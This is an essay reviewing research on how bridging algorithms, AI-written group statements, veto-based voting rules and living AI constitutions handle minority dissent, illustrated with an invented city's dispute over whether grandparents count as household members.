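X replaced its majority rule with bridging on 28 February 2022. To see whether this changed how people behaved, Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Raters' estimated positions formed less distinct camps after the switch. This was also true of people who took part in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain the change.

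The researchers also measured how neatly contributors split into two camps that approved of their own side's notes and rejected the other's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect split, the figure fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of mainly negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors rejected one another's work more often, but their rejections followed the division between camps less closely.

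The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that bridging caused these changes. The number of people rating notes roughly doubled between the two periods. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and the study doesn't examine whether the topics of the rated notes changed. It covers only notes in English.

The study offers little evidence that notes improved. Ten outsiders rated each of 160 notes, and they rated the later ones higher on average, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers drew these notes at random from everything contributors wrote, whether or not X published it, so the test can't show that the new rule chose better notes than the old one.

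In September 2022 X introduced an incentive that may discourage honest disagreement. A volunteer earns points, called Rating Impact, when her rating matches a note's eventual verdict, and loses points when it doesn't. She needs enough points before X lets her write notes, and she loses that permission if X judges at least three of her last five notes unhelpful.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, model a rater who wants to be honest but also wants to match the verdict. If her honest rating is $r$, the verdict she expects is $m$, and she gives her own opinion a weight of $\rho$, her best choice is

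$$\rho r + (1 - \rho)m.$$

Suppose she thinks a note deserves 0.2, expects X to approve it ($m = 1$), and weights the two equally. She will aim for 0.6 and choose the closest option, "somewhat helpful". Like the officers in Sunstein's cascade, she has a sensible reason to withhold her opinion.

This also interferes with the bridging rule, because the software estimates people's positions from their ratings. Alimohammadi and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, such ratings make the model's helpfulness estimates wrong for at least some notes, however much data it has. The ratings can also cause the model to place a moderate member of the minority on the majority's side, so that her approval no longer counts as agreement from the minority.

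The ratings fit this account. After X introduced the incentive, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how closely each note's position matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. They may have had little reason to spend time on notes that were unlikely to get a verdict and earn them points.

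Alimohammadi and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022, which may have changed who took part and what they argued about.

Both research teams saw raters' positions move closer together. Bertani and colleagues treat this as a fall in polarisation, while Alimohammadi and colleagues treat it as evidence that the minority was conforming. They studied different changes to the system, so both could be right. But it's impossible to tell from ratings alone whether a person has become more open to the other side's notes or has learned to predict the verdict. X could investigate this by asking some volunteers to rate notes privately, with no effect on their points, and comparing the results with ordinary ratings.

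X's filter against divergent raters raises a similar problem because it can exclude people for disagreeing. It may also offer little protection. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), rater bias affected the algorithm's errors in much the same way whether the filter was on or off.

### Why X might be right to hide a note

Hiding notes that don't win support across opposing groups is a deliberate safeguard. A note appears directly beneath someone else's post, where readers may take it as an agreed correction. Under the majority rule, a well-organised political group could put its own opinion there. When X replaced that rule, it told contributors in a banner that the new requirement "helps prevent one-sided ratings". Bertani and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off in which X labels fewer posts, but the labels it does apply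 have broader agreement.

This is a good argument on X, because the person whose post attracted the note can keep posting. If the ten raters in the earlier example block a note, the ninety can still reply to the post. However, some false posts stay uncorrected, and others spread before a correction arrives. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that a post's first helpful note typically appeared about 15 hours after the post, and the average was nearly 66 hours because some took much longer. Half of a post's reposts usually happen within about six hours.

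The argument is weaker when the hidden text is an objection to an existing rule. If the city published only objections that won support across opposing groups, residents who were happy with its definition of a household could keep the families' complaint from being published by voting against it. A rule designed to stop the majority from speaking for everyone would then help the majority avoid criticism. Mill's argument supports publishing the complaint, since the city may rely on its definition only while people are free to contest it.

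The city could use bridging only to decide which statements it may present as common ground. It could list the others separately and show how much support each one had in each group.

### Proposed repairs

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how consistent they are instead of how often they match the verdict. The software would first fit the usual model, then measure how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions. In a second fit, each rater's weight would be

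$$w_u = \frac{1}{\sigma_u^2},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the typical size of that gap. A rater who usually misses the prediction by 0.1 would count nine times as much as one who misses it by 0.3. Someone who reliably rejects notes that the majority likes would keep her influence, because the model already takes her position into account.

On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%. That gain is modest, and a method can predict ratings well without finding accurate notes. A partisan who always votes with her own side is easy to predict, so the method might give her more weight than a thoughtful person who sometimes changes her mind. The researchers haven't tested whether raters would be more honest under this method.

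Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how many ratings the busiest people can submit, or giving their ratings less weight. This would reduce the power of a few hundred enthusiasts, but most notes already lack a verdict, and a strict limit could leave even more without enough ratings. Giving heavy raters' ratings less weight would at least keep them in the system.

For small languages, Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters rather than lowering the threshold for publication, because a coordinated group could take over most easily where few people take part. Chuai and colleagues suggest detecting coordinated ratings and letting professional fact-checkers lead on the most serious or political subjects. Experts could make the results more stable, but X would have to decide who counts as an expert, and using volunteers is appealing partly because it avoids that decision.

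These repairs would change which notes X publishes, but they wouldn't give people anywhere to explain why they reject one. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues propose separating factual notes from arguments about whether a post needs a note, with a structured space for the arguments. Software such as the Habermas Machine instead drafts new wording that divided groups might accept. A separate space for argument would suit disputes that no wording can settle, provided readers of a published note can find the objections to it.

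## Group statements written by AI, and a veto for minorities

The Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, is software from Google DeepMind that writes a statement on behalf of people who disagree, then revises it in response to their criticism. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and what happened when thousands of people used it.

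### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five residents of the invented city use the software to discuss whether grandparents belong to a household. Each privately writes a short paragraph giving her view and reasons, and the residents never talk to one another. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the software then holds two rounds of voting, one simulated and one real.

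1. A language model reads the five paragraphs and writes 16 possible group statements.
2. A reward model predicts how each resident would rank the 16, based on what she wrote. It makes a separate prediction for each person.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The software repeats these steps until it has four winners. The residents rank the four themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
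5. Each resident privately criticises that statement. The software uses the critiques to write new versions, and the residents rank those.
6. The residents choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements and counts how many people prefer each. A statement that wins all its comparisons wins outright, but sometimes none does. Suppose four people rank three statements A, B, C, three people rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 7 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The method breaks this cycle by comparing chains of wins, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A to B to C has a strength of 7, which is more than the 6 for C's direct win over A, so A is the overall winner.

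Tessler and colleagues chose this method because several copies of the same statement can't split the vote. That matters when a language model writes the candidate statements, since many of them may be nearly alike.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited online. In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the software's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators weren't professionals, and they couldn't revise their statements after critiques.

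The software's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

The software also left groups less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score didn't change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without receiving a group statement, so the statement seems to have an effect beyond that of reading other people's views. A statement written by a person might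 work just as well, because opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. Groups again became less divided, and there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit didn't move.

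### What happened to minority views

The researchers estimated how strongly each side had influenced the group statements. They used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, which let them place every opinion and group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

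According to the researchers, the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to criticise it, and the revision then moves towards the minority. This is the most encouraging result for dissenters, because their objections had a measurable effect on the text. But the measure records only where a statement falls between the two sides, and a statement could fall in the right place without including any of the minority's reasons.

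The participants' own opinions, however, tended to move towards the majority view. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. People in the minority may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may have given in to pressure. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority, which counts against the idea that repetition wore people down. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later added, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. However, people don't always notice such pressure.

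### Agreement as the target

Some critics think the software is designed for the wrong purpose. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design narrows what counts as political, simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role. Participants write and rank without ever having to answer one another. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how inclusive it is. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe also argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

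In the housing dispute, for example, nearly every resident could approve the statement "Families should be able to care for one another". It would score well, and the council could publish it as common ground while keeping the rule that excludes grandparents.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In their 2026 paper, they suggest that common ground could take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". A statement like that would help the families, because the council could see what they still objected to. But the software is trained to write statements that people approve of, so it will report a remaining disagreement only if that makes the statement more popular. Zaghouani's proposal, which is untested, would require every statement to include at least one minority criticism and name any conflict of values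 it leaves unresolved. It would also let participants challenge a clause that misrepresented them.

The 2026 paper also discusses weaknesses at each stage of the process:

- The language model has no special mechanism for producing a varied set of candidates. It only avoids writing exactly the same statement twice.
- The reward model may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions so that they can correct them.
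- Participants might misstate their opinions to pull the result towards their side.
- In much larger groups, a search for approval might produce short, bland statements.

The experiments used groups of no more than five. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and combining the statements in two further rounds. Residents could inspect the text at every level. But if a tenth of the residents held a minority view and were spread evenly, each table would have only one such resident. A view that got a single sentence in each table's statement could easily be dropped in the next round.

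Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. They hadn't seen any statements written by such software, so their views might change with experience.

### Why an average is not a guarantee

A minority weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups, so the minority could have had no influence in some of them. For example, the average would still be 0.36 if the minority had a weight of 0.54 in two-thirds of the groups and zero in the rest.

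Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method can't rule this out because it favours majorities. Suppose ten residents rank ten statements. Six put "A household means parents and their children" first, and the other four put it last. That statement beats each of the others by 6 to 4 and wins, however strongly the four object.

They propose replacing this with a test that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in 1981, called the proportional veto core. Let $n$ be the number of voters, $T$ a coalition of them, and $\mu(S)$ the share of all the alternatives that belong to a set $S$. The coalition can block statement $a$ if every member prefers everything in $S$ to $a$, and

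$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}.$$

The core is the set of statements that no coalition can block. A small coalition can block a statement only if its members all prefer nearly every other statement to it.

With ten voters and ten equally weighted statements, a single voter who ranks a statement last prefers the other nine, which have a combined share of 0.9. She can't block the statement because she would need a share above $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$. Two voters who rank it last can block it, because they need a share above only 0.8. The four residents who ranked the narrow definition last need a share above only 0.6, so they can easily block the statement that won under the Schulze method.

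The majority can also veto statements. If its six members agree on which five statements are worst, they can block all five, possibly including the four-person minority's favourite. The veto therefore tends to favour statements that neither side finds intolerable.

Unlike Polis and Community Notes, this test protects the families even if no software identifies them as a group, because any set of voters can form a coalition. But if they are 2% of residents, they can block a statement only when they all rank more than 98% of the alternatives above it.

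### Which statements count as alternatives

When a language model writes the statements, a statement's share is the probability that the model produces it. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Any coalition larger than 1% of voters can block the insult, because its members all prefer the neutral summaries.

The Schulze method could do much worse here. If voters regard the 99 neutral statements as interchangeable, the method in effect treats them as one option, so a slight majority that enjoyed the insult could make it the group's statement. Treating similar statements this way keeps them from splitting the vote, but it also means the method does not account for how unusual the insult was.

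But the veto can fail if the model leaves out what the minority wants. Suppose nine of the ten statements define a household as parents and their children in slightly different words, and only one includes grandparents. The four residents who want grandparents included can block at most the three wordings they like least, which leaves six versions of the narrow definition that they can't block.

This could easily happen with a chatbot if preference training has left it almost unable to express a minority's view. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a model without this training, or one trained specifically for this task. Another option is to pick a resident at random for each statement and ask the model to write it from her point of view. If the model represented people accurately, a view held by 40% of residents would then appear in about 40% of the statements. Whoever chooses the method also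 determines how effective the veto is, so residents should be able to contest that choice.

### Finding a statement nobody can block

A language model can write endless statements, so voters can't rank them all. The core, which is the set of statements that no group of voters can block, might also be empty. If there is always another statement that everyone likes better, all the voters together can block any statement.

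Chooi and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and let a coalition block a statement only if

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon.$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, the two voters in the earlier example would need a share above 0.9 and could no longer block the statement they rank last, though three voters still could. A statement's critical $\varepsilon$ is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it, and a lower value means better common ground. The narrow definition that four out of ten voters rank last has a critical $\varepsilon$ of $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$.

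To find an acceptable statement, the model first writes a batch of statements. The organisers then pick a resident at random, ask which statement she likes least, and delete it. They repeat this until only one statement is left. If the batch is large enough, that statement will very probably be in the core, within the chosen tolerance.

The method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ statements and questions, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number needed. That number doesn't depend on how many residents there are, which makes the method attractive for a large city. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no other method using these kinds of questions can do substantially better in the worst case.

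For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the guarantee still requires about 10,800 statements under their formula, too many for anyone to pick a least favourite from. Residents could compare two statements at a time instead, but that would take far more questions. A batch of 30 would already have a 95% chance of containing an acceptable statement, so most of the effort goes into finding out which one it is.

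### Tests with simulated voters

Much smaller batches worked well in tests, but the voters were simulated. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, write 100 statements in the voices of 100 invented Americans. The model then ranked all the statements as each of those people might. Each voting rule used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements.

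On abortion, a rule based on the veto chose statements with an average critical $\varepsilon$ of 0.0008, compared with 0.0108 for the Schulze method and 0.0865 for choosing the statement with the most first places. The Schulze average is still low. The Schulze method's bias towards majorities seldom caused serious trouble in these data, although an average can hide bad cases here too. The rules came out in the same order on a public collection of preference data from real settings.

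The researchers also asked GPT to write a common-ground statement itself. This worked well for a politically mixed population and badly for a conservative one. The table gives the average critical $\varepsilon$ on abortion.

| How the statement was chosen | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT, told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
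| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

When GPT had only the topic to work from, its statement suited conservative voters less than a randomly chosen statement did. Chooi and colleagues had expected a problem like this because developers train such models to suit the general population. A city that asked a chatbot to summarise the common ground in an unusual neighbourhood could run into the same problem. Asking residents which statements they dislike would protect them better than describing the residents to the chatbot.

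A language model generated both the opinions and the rankings, so the tests can't show how real minorities would use a veto. Real people might also lie about which statement they like least.

### AI delegates

Simulated voters can also take part in real deliberations. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It later joins discussions without her, writes an opinion in her name, and ranks the proposed group statements, and it can propose one itself. The Schulze method then picks the winner from the agents' rankings. The user can edit or withdraw anything the agent has written, and a weekly email shows her the contribution that seems most likely to misrepresent her.

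This could give a say to people who have no time for meetings, but the agents' opinions tended to sound alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion. When an agent first interviewed its user about the topic, the average was 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

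Only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic, and similar opinions could still be accurate, since users may agree. But Low and colleagues think the results suggest that the language model's own assumptions influenced the opinions. If so, a minority's views could be lost before anyone votes. An agent without the information that its user lives with her grandmother won't use her veto against the narrow definition. A city that allowed delegates should therefore at least require an interview on each topic.

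### Several statements instead of one

A veto can stop the council from presenting the narrow definition as common ground, but it doesn't ensure that the council reads the families' own view. Another approach, generative social choice, produces a short list of statements that together represent the population. Suppose the city wants five statements to represent 100 residents. Each statement should then represent about 20 people, so 20 residents who agree that grandparents belong in the household should get a statement expressing that view, even if the other 80 don't approve it.

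The two approaches protect minorities in different ways. A single statement from the veto core has to be tolerable to every group with enough votes to block it, so it may be vague. A list can include statements that contradict one another, so it preserves disagreement much better. A list works well when the council wants to learn what residents think, but the council will still have to choose one rule for allocating flats.

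Generative social choice also gives the language model a harder task. Chooi and colleagues explain that the model has to find the statement that best serves a particular set of people, whereas in the veto method it only has to keep writing statements. Very small minorities can still be left out. If the list has five places, two families who agree only with each other are not entitled to one.

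## Recording dissent in the rules themselves

A council that must choose one rule can record the losing position in the same document as the winning one. Judges in many countries already do something similar when they write dissenting opinions.

### Dissenting opinions in courts

When judges on a panel disagree, the majority's judgment binds everyone. Many courts let a judge who voted against it publish her reasons in a dissenting opinion. Raffaelli (2012), in *Dissenting opinions in the Supreme Courts of the Member States*, distinguishes this from a concurring opinion, in which a judge agrees with the result for different reasons. The judges' discussions can stay secret even where their dissents are public. Raffaelli found general agreement that dissents work best when judges write few of them, keep them respectful, and show them to their colleagues in advance. The majority can then answer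 the dissent or improve its own reasoning.

A dissent has no legal force, and most never become law, but later judges can adopt one. Smith Betts, an unemployed farm worker, faced a robbery charge in Maryland without a lawyer because he couldn't afford one. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Constitution didn't generally require the state to provide one. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that no one facing a serious charge should go without a lawyer because of poverty. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Court unanimously overruled *Betts*, and Black wrote the opinion.

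Some courts forbid dissents altogether. I-CONnect's *Dissenting from the Venice Commission on Dissenting Opinions* lists six EU countries where this is the case, including France and Italy, along with the Court of Justice of the EU. So nobody outside that court can tell whether any judge disagreed with its rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet.

The ban began partly because judges spoke for the king, who could have only one will. Its modern defenders argue that published dissents weaken respect for judgments and make the law less clear. They also argue that secrecy protects judges from governments that might punish them for their votes. This is a serious concern in international courts, where judges may depend on their own governments for reappointment. Raffaelli cites studies in which judges at the International Court of Justice sided with their own country in roughly 76–86% of cases. The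 pattern was weaker at the European Court of Human Rights. In important cases where that court found a violation, judges from the country concerned dissented in its favour 16% of the time, compared with 8% for other judges.

Šimáčková (2021), in *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts*, takes the opposite view, that dissents protect judges' independence and make decisions more legitimate. A judge who can dissent doesn't have to put her name to reasoning she thinks is wrong. The two sides worry about different pressures, one from governments and the other from colleagues. A housing officer on a city panel could face both, so the city might publish the panel's dissents without naming who wrote them.

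Judges who are allowed to dissent may seldom do so. Paulus (2019), a German constitutional judge, said that he rarely wrote a dissent and that several of his colleagues had never written or joined one.

### What Collective Constitutional AI left out

Some developers now give their AI models a written constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language. During training, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace some human ratings. Because people can read the principles, they can argue about them.

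In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the American public to write such a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how 1,002 adults used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest their own. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't balance it by race. The organisers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

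Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant, which left 275. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and kept those that scored at least 0.723. They chose that cutoff, which had no principled basis, to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two documents were alike. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

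Statements that divided the groups didn't go into the constitution. Huang and colleagues give two examples: that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among the 21 statements the researchers wrote to start the discussion. They published the rejected examples in an appendix and the votes online, but someone who reads only the constitution won't learn that people disagreed.

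Leaving out both statements didn't settle the dispute. The finished constitution tells the model to encourage the common good and to respect human autonomy, and sometimes the model can't do both. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. Training therefore determined how the model would handle a dispute that the public couldn't resolve, and nobody could see the outcome.

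*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to criticise the process as a kind of majority rule. Group-informed consensus multiplies the groups' approval rates, so a statement could score 0.723 only if at least 72% of each group supported it. The smaller group could therefore block anything it disliked but, as under other bridging rules, couldn't get its own principles adopted.

The researchers considered keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more weight in training. That would have preserved some minority views, but the model would still have had no information about which principles were in dispute. Anthropic's own 2023 account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, says openly that the organisers made many such judgement calls and that reasonable people could disagree with their moderation.

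### Settled, contested or underdetermined

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose keeping disagreements in the constitution itself. Their proposal is for a model that a country builds for its own public, with Denmark as the example. Members of the public would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. Each provision would have one of three statuses.

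- A provision is settled when the committee can write it without a material objection. Human rights and hard limits on what the model may do are always settled.
- A provision is contested when people still disagree in good faith after deliberating. The constitution then contains a primary formulation and at least one minority formulation, and records who proposed each and why.
- A provision is underdetermined when the committee deliberately leaves a question open until someone uses the model. For example, a model that operates in several countries may have to follow different data laws in each.

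Anyone can ask the committee to mark a provision as contested, but they must show that the disagreement passes three tests. It must survive informed deliberation, meaning that more information wouldn't resolve it. It must be held by a constituency, not just by individuals. And it must be about values, because evidence can settle a dispute about facts. Beltoft and colleagues put the burden of proof on the proposer so that contested status stays rare and the committee can't use it to avoid hard decisions.

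Suppose the invented city writes a constitution for its housing chatbot. The families with grandparents would probably pass all three tests, because they and the majority understand each other and share a way of life, and no study could prove who belongs to a household. The man who avoids hospitals would fail the third test if he argued only that hospital visits are a poor measure of harm. The city should investigate his claim and correct the measure, since recording the claim as a minority opinion would leave a mistake in place.

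Under these tests, a committee could tell any group of dissenters that they would agree if they were better informed. A single resident with a good argument has no constituency, and people who share a problem but have never met will struggle to show that they form one. Families who work long hours may also find it hard to meet the burden of proof. The city could reduce these problems by having staff help proposers and letting proposers appeal when the committee refuses.

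Beltoft and colleagues want the committee that writes the primary text to write the minority text too. They argue that if less skilled drafters wrote it, the minority could lose the argument through poor wording. But then people who mostly rejected the families' case would be writing it, whereas a dissenting judge writes her own opinion. The city could have the committee's drafters write the minority text and require the families' approval before recording it, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels agree on a statement of concerns with the dissenter.

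The committee would revisit every contested provision at scheduled reviews. It could mark a provision as settled if the disagreement had disappeared, or make the minority formulation the primary one. It would need to ask the families before concluding that they no longer objected, because they might only have moved away or given up.

Such a record gives a later committee a ready-made alternative, as Black's dissent did. It also lets outsiders check whether one group keeps losing, which they couldn't do if the constitution contained only the winning texts. If the families' position is the minority formulation in every dispute for ten years, someone should ask whether the committee is treating them fairly.

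### A sample provision

The invented city's provision on households might look like this:

Provision 14, on who belongs to a household, is marked as contested and has two formulations for advising on housing need. The primary formulation treats parents and their children as one household and grandparents as a separate one. A majority of the residents' panel proposed it because large flats are scarce and counting grandparents would make other families wait longer. The minority formulation treats grandparents as part of the household if they live with their children and grandchildren or want to. Families who care for grandparents at home proposed it because they regard this care as a duty and separate flats would make it harder. The disagreement remained after two panel meetings. The committee drafted both texts, and the families approved the second. The next review is in two years.

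The provision governs only what the chatbot does, so the council still allocates flats under its own rule. Beltoft and colleagues describe three ways a model could act on a provision like this.

The chatbot could present both positions, an approach that Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. If a resident asked whether her mother counted as part of her household, it would tell her that the council's rule excludes her mother and that some families dispute this. She would then know that she could join an existing objection.

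Alternatively, the chatbot could follow the primary formulation by default and the minority one where it suits the setting. For example, a housing association that lets flats to three-generation families could use the minority formulation when advising its own applicants, while the council's staff keep the default.

The chatbot could also pass the case to a person instead of deciding it. If the council used it to sort applications for emergency housing, it could send every family with grandparents to an officer. This makes most sense when a wrong answer could do serious harm, but it takes staff time. It helps the families only if the officer may depart from the rule.

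Beltoft and colleagues leave this choice to the people who train and deploy the model, because different provisions call for different treatment. That is reasonable, but it means a city could carefully record the minority formulation without ever letting it affect what the chatbot does. The city should therefore publish which of the three methods it uses for each contested provision.

### Testing the process on simulated citizens

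An open process might attract people who want to wreck it. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half randomly chosen citizens. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens proposed provisions, each either harmful or harmless. Some citizens were hostile and used one of two attacks. Under "capture" they mostly proposed harmful provisions, and under "dilution" they flooded the committee with false claims that provisions were contested. The researchers counted a run as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless.

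| Attack | Largest share of hostile citizens at which at least 95% of runs succeeded |
|---|---|
| Capture | 55% |
| A mixture of both | 65% |
| Dilution | 80% |

The paper's main result is that the constitution stays stable when half of the citizens are hostile, if people acting in good faith hold 75% of the committee's seats. The 75% comes from assuming that every developer is honest. With 25 honest developers and half of the 25 citizen members hostile, people acting in good faith hold about 37.5 of the 50 seats.

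The voting rules explain why this works. In the simulation, an honest member wrongly votes for a harmful provision 15% of the time, and a hostile member votes for it 95% of the time. The expected number of votes for a harmful provision is therefore

$$37.5 \times 0.15 + 12.5 \times 0.95 = 17.5,$$

well below the 25 it needs. If citizens held all 50 seats and half of them were hostile, the same calculation would give 27.5 votes, and harmful provisions would usually pass. The protection therefore comes largely from the developers. Beltoft and colleagues found that giving developers 75% of the seats made the process almost immune to hostile citizens, but they acknowledge that this leaves citizens with less power.

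Even with no hostile citizens, the committee granted only 82% of genuine claims that a provision was contested, mainly because it lacked time. It could handle 20 items a round, and the 20 new proposals already filled that capacity, so every claim lengthened the queue. Under the dilution attack, the committee granted only 46% of genuine claims, averaged across all levels of hostility. A city that adopted this process would need to reserve time for claims of dissent, or people could silence a minority by keeping the committee busy.

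The simulation can't show whether its assumptions are true. Nobody knows how often real committee members would recognise a harmful provision. The simulation gives every provision a correct label, harmful or harmless, but people often disagree about which provisions are harmful. Its hostile citizens don't coordinate, and it includes no developer with a commercial interest in the outcome. It also has no constituencies, so it can't test whether a committee would recognise one. Beltoft and colleagues haven't trained a model on a living constitution, so nobody has shown that a model would treat contested provisions as intended.

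### Do people accept decisions they lose?

Recording dissent might also help people accept a decision that went against them. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of encouraging it, but neither involved a written minority formulation.

They randomly assigned 181 people in the US to four groups. One group had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and their views on work. Another explored a chart that placed interviewees by how strongly software predicted they would support a proposal, and could play recordings of the interviewees describing their experiences. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and each time saw a simulated decision that went against their vote.

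The table shows the chart's effect, in standard deviations, on people who hadn't been interviewed. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.71 means that an average person who saw the chart reported more trust than about three-quarters of those who didn't.

| Outcome | Effect of the chart | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Said they learned about the topics | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 |
| Understood how the group decided | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
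| Trusted the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Were willing to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Said their views had shifted | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.63 |
| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Changed their support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |
| Became more certain of their position | −0.13 | −0.33 to 0.07 |

The first three effects are large and clear. The next three are weaker, and none would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People said their views had shifted, but their answers before and after showed no meaningful change. The chart also didn't clearly make people more curious about one another or more willing to talk.

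The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other outcomes. It also weakened the benefit of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took the loss harder. If that is right, a council that invites people to explain themselves at length may face more resentment when it decides against them.

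The experiment was small, relied on self-reports, and involved decisions with no real consequences. It can't show which part of the chart mattered, or whether families would feel the same after losing a flat.

### Being heard without having influence

Participants in this experiment had no influence on the results, which the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers chose which interviewees appeared on each person's chart so that average support would match the fixed result. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real until they heard their own recording, which convinced them, correctly, that the people on the chart were genuine. This was a legitimate way to study how people react to losing, but it also shows that an institution could increase trust in a decision without letting anyone affect it.

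A minority formulation could serve the same purpose. A council might record the families' position, praise them for contributing, and confirm the primary text at every review for twenty years. Beltoft and colleagues call the general danger participation washing, and concede that it is hard to prevent by design. They use Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969), which separates consulting people from sharing power with them. They place most public input to their own process in the range Arnstein called tokenism, because only the committee can decide. Mushkani sets a higher standard, procedural standing, which people have when they can influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system rather than merely supply it with data.

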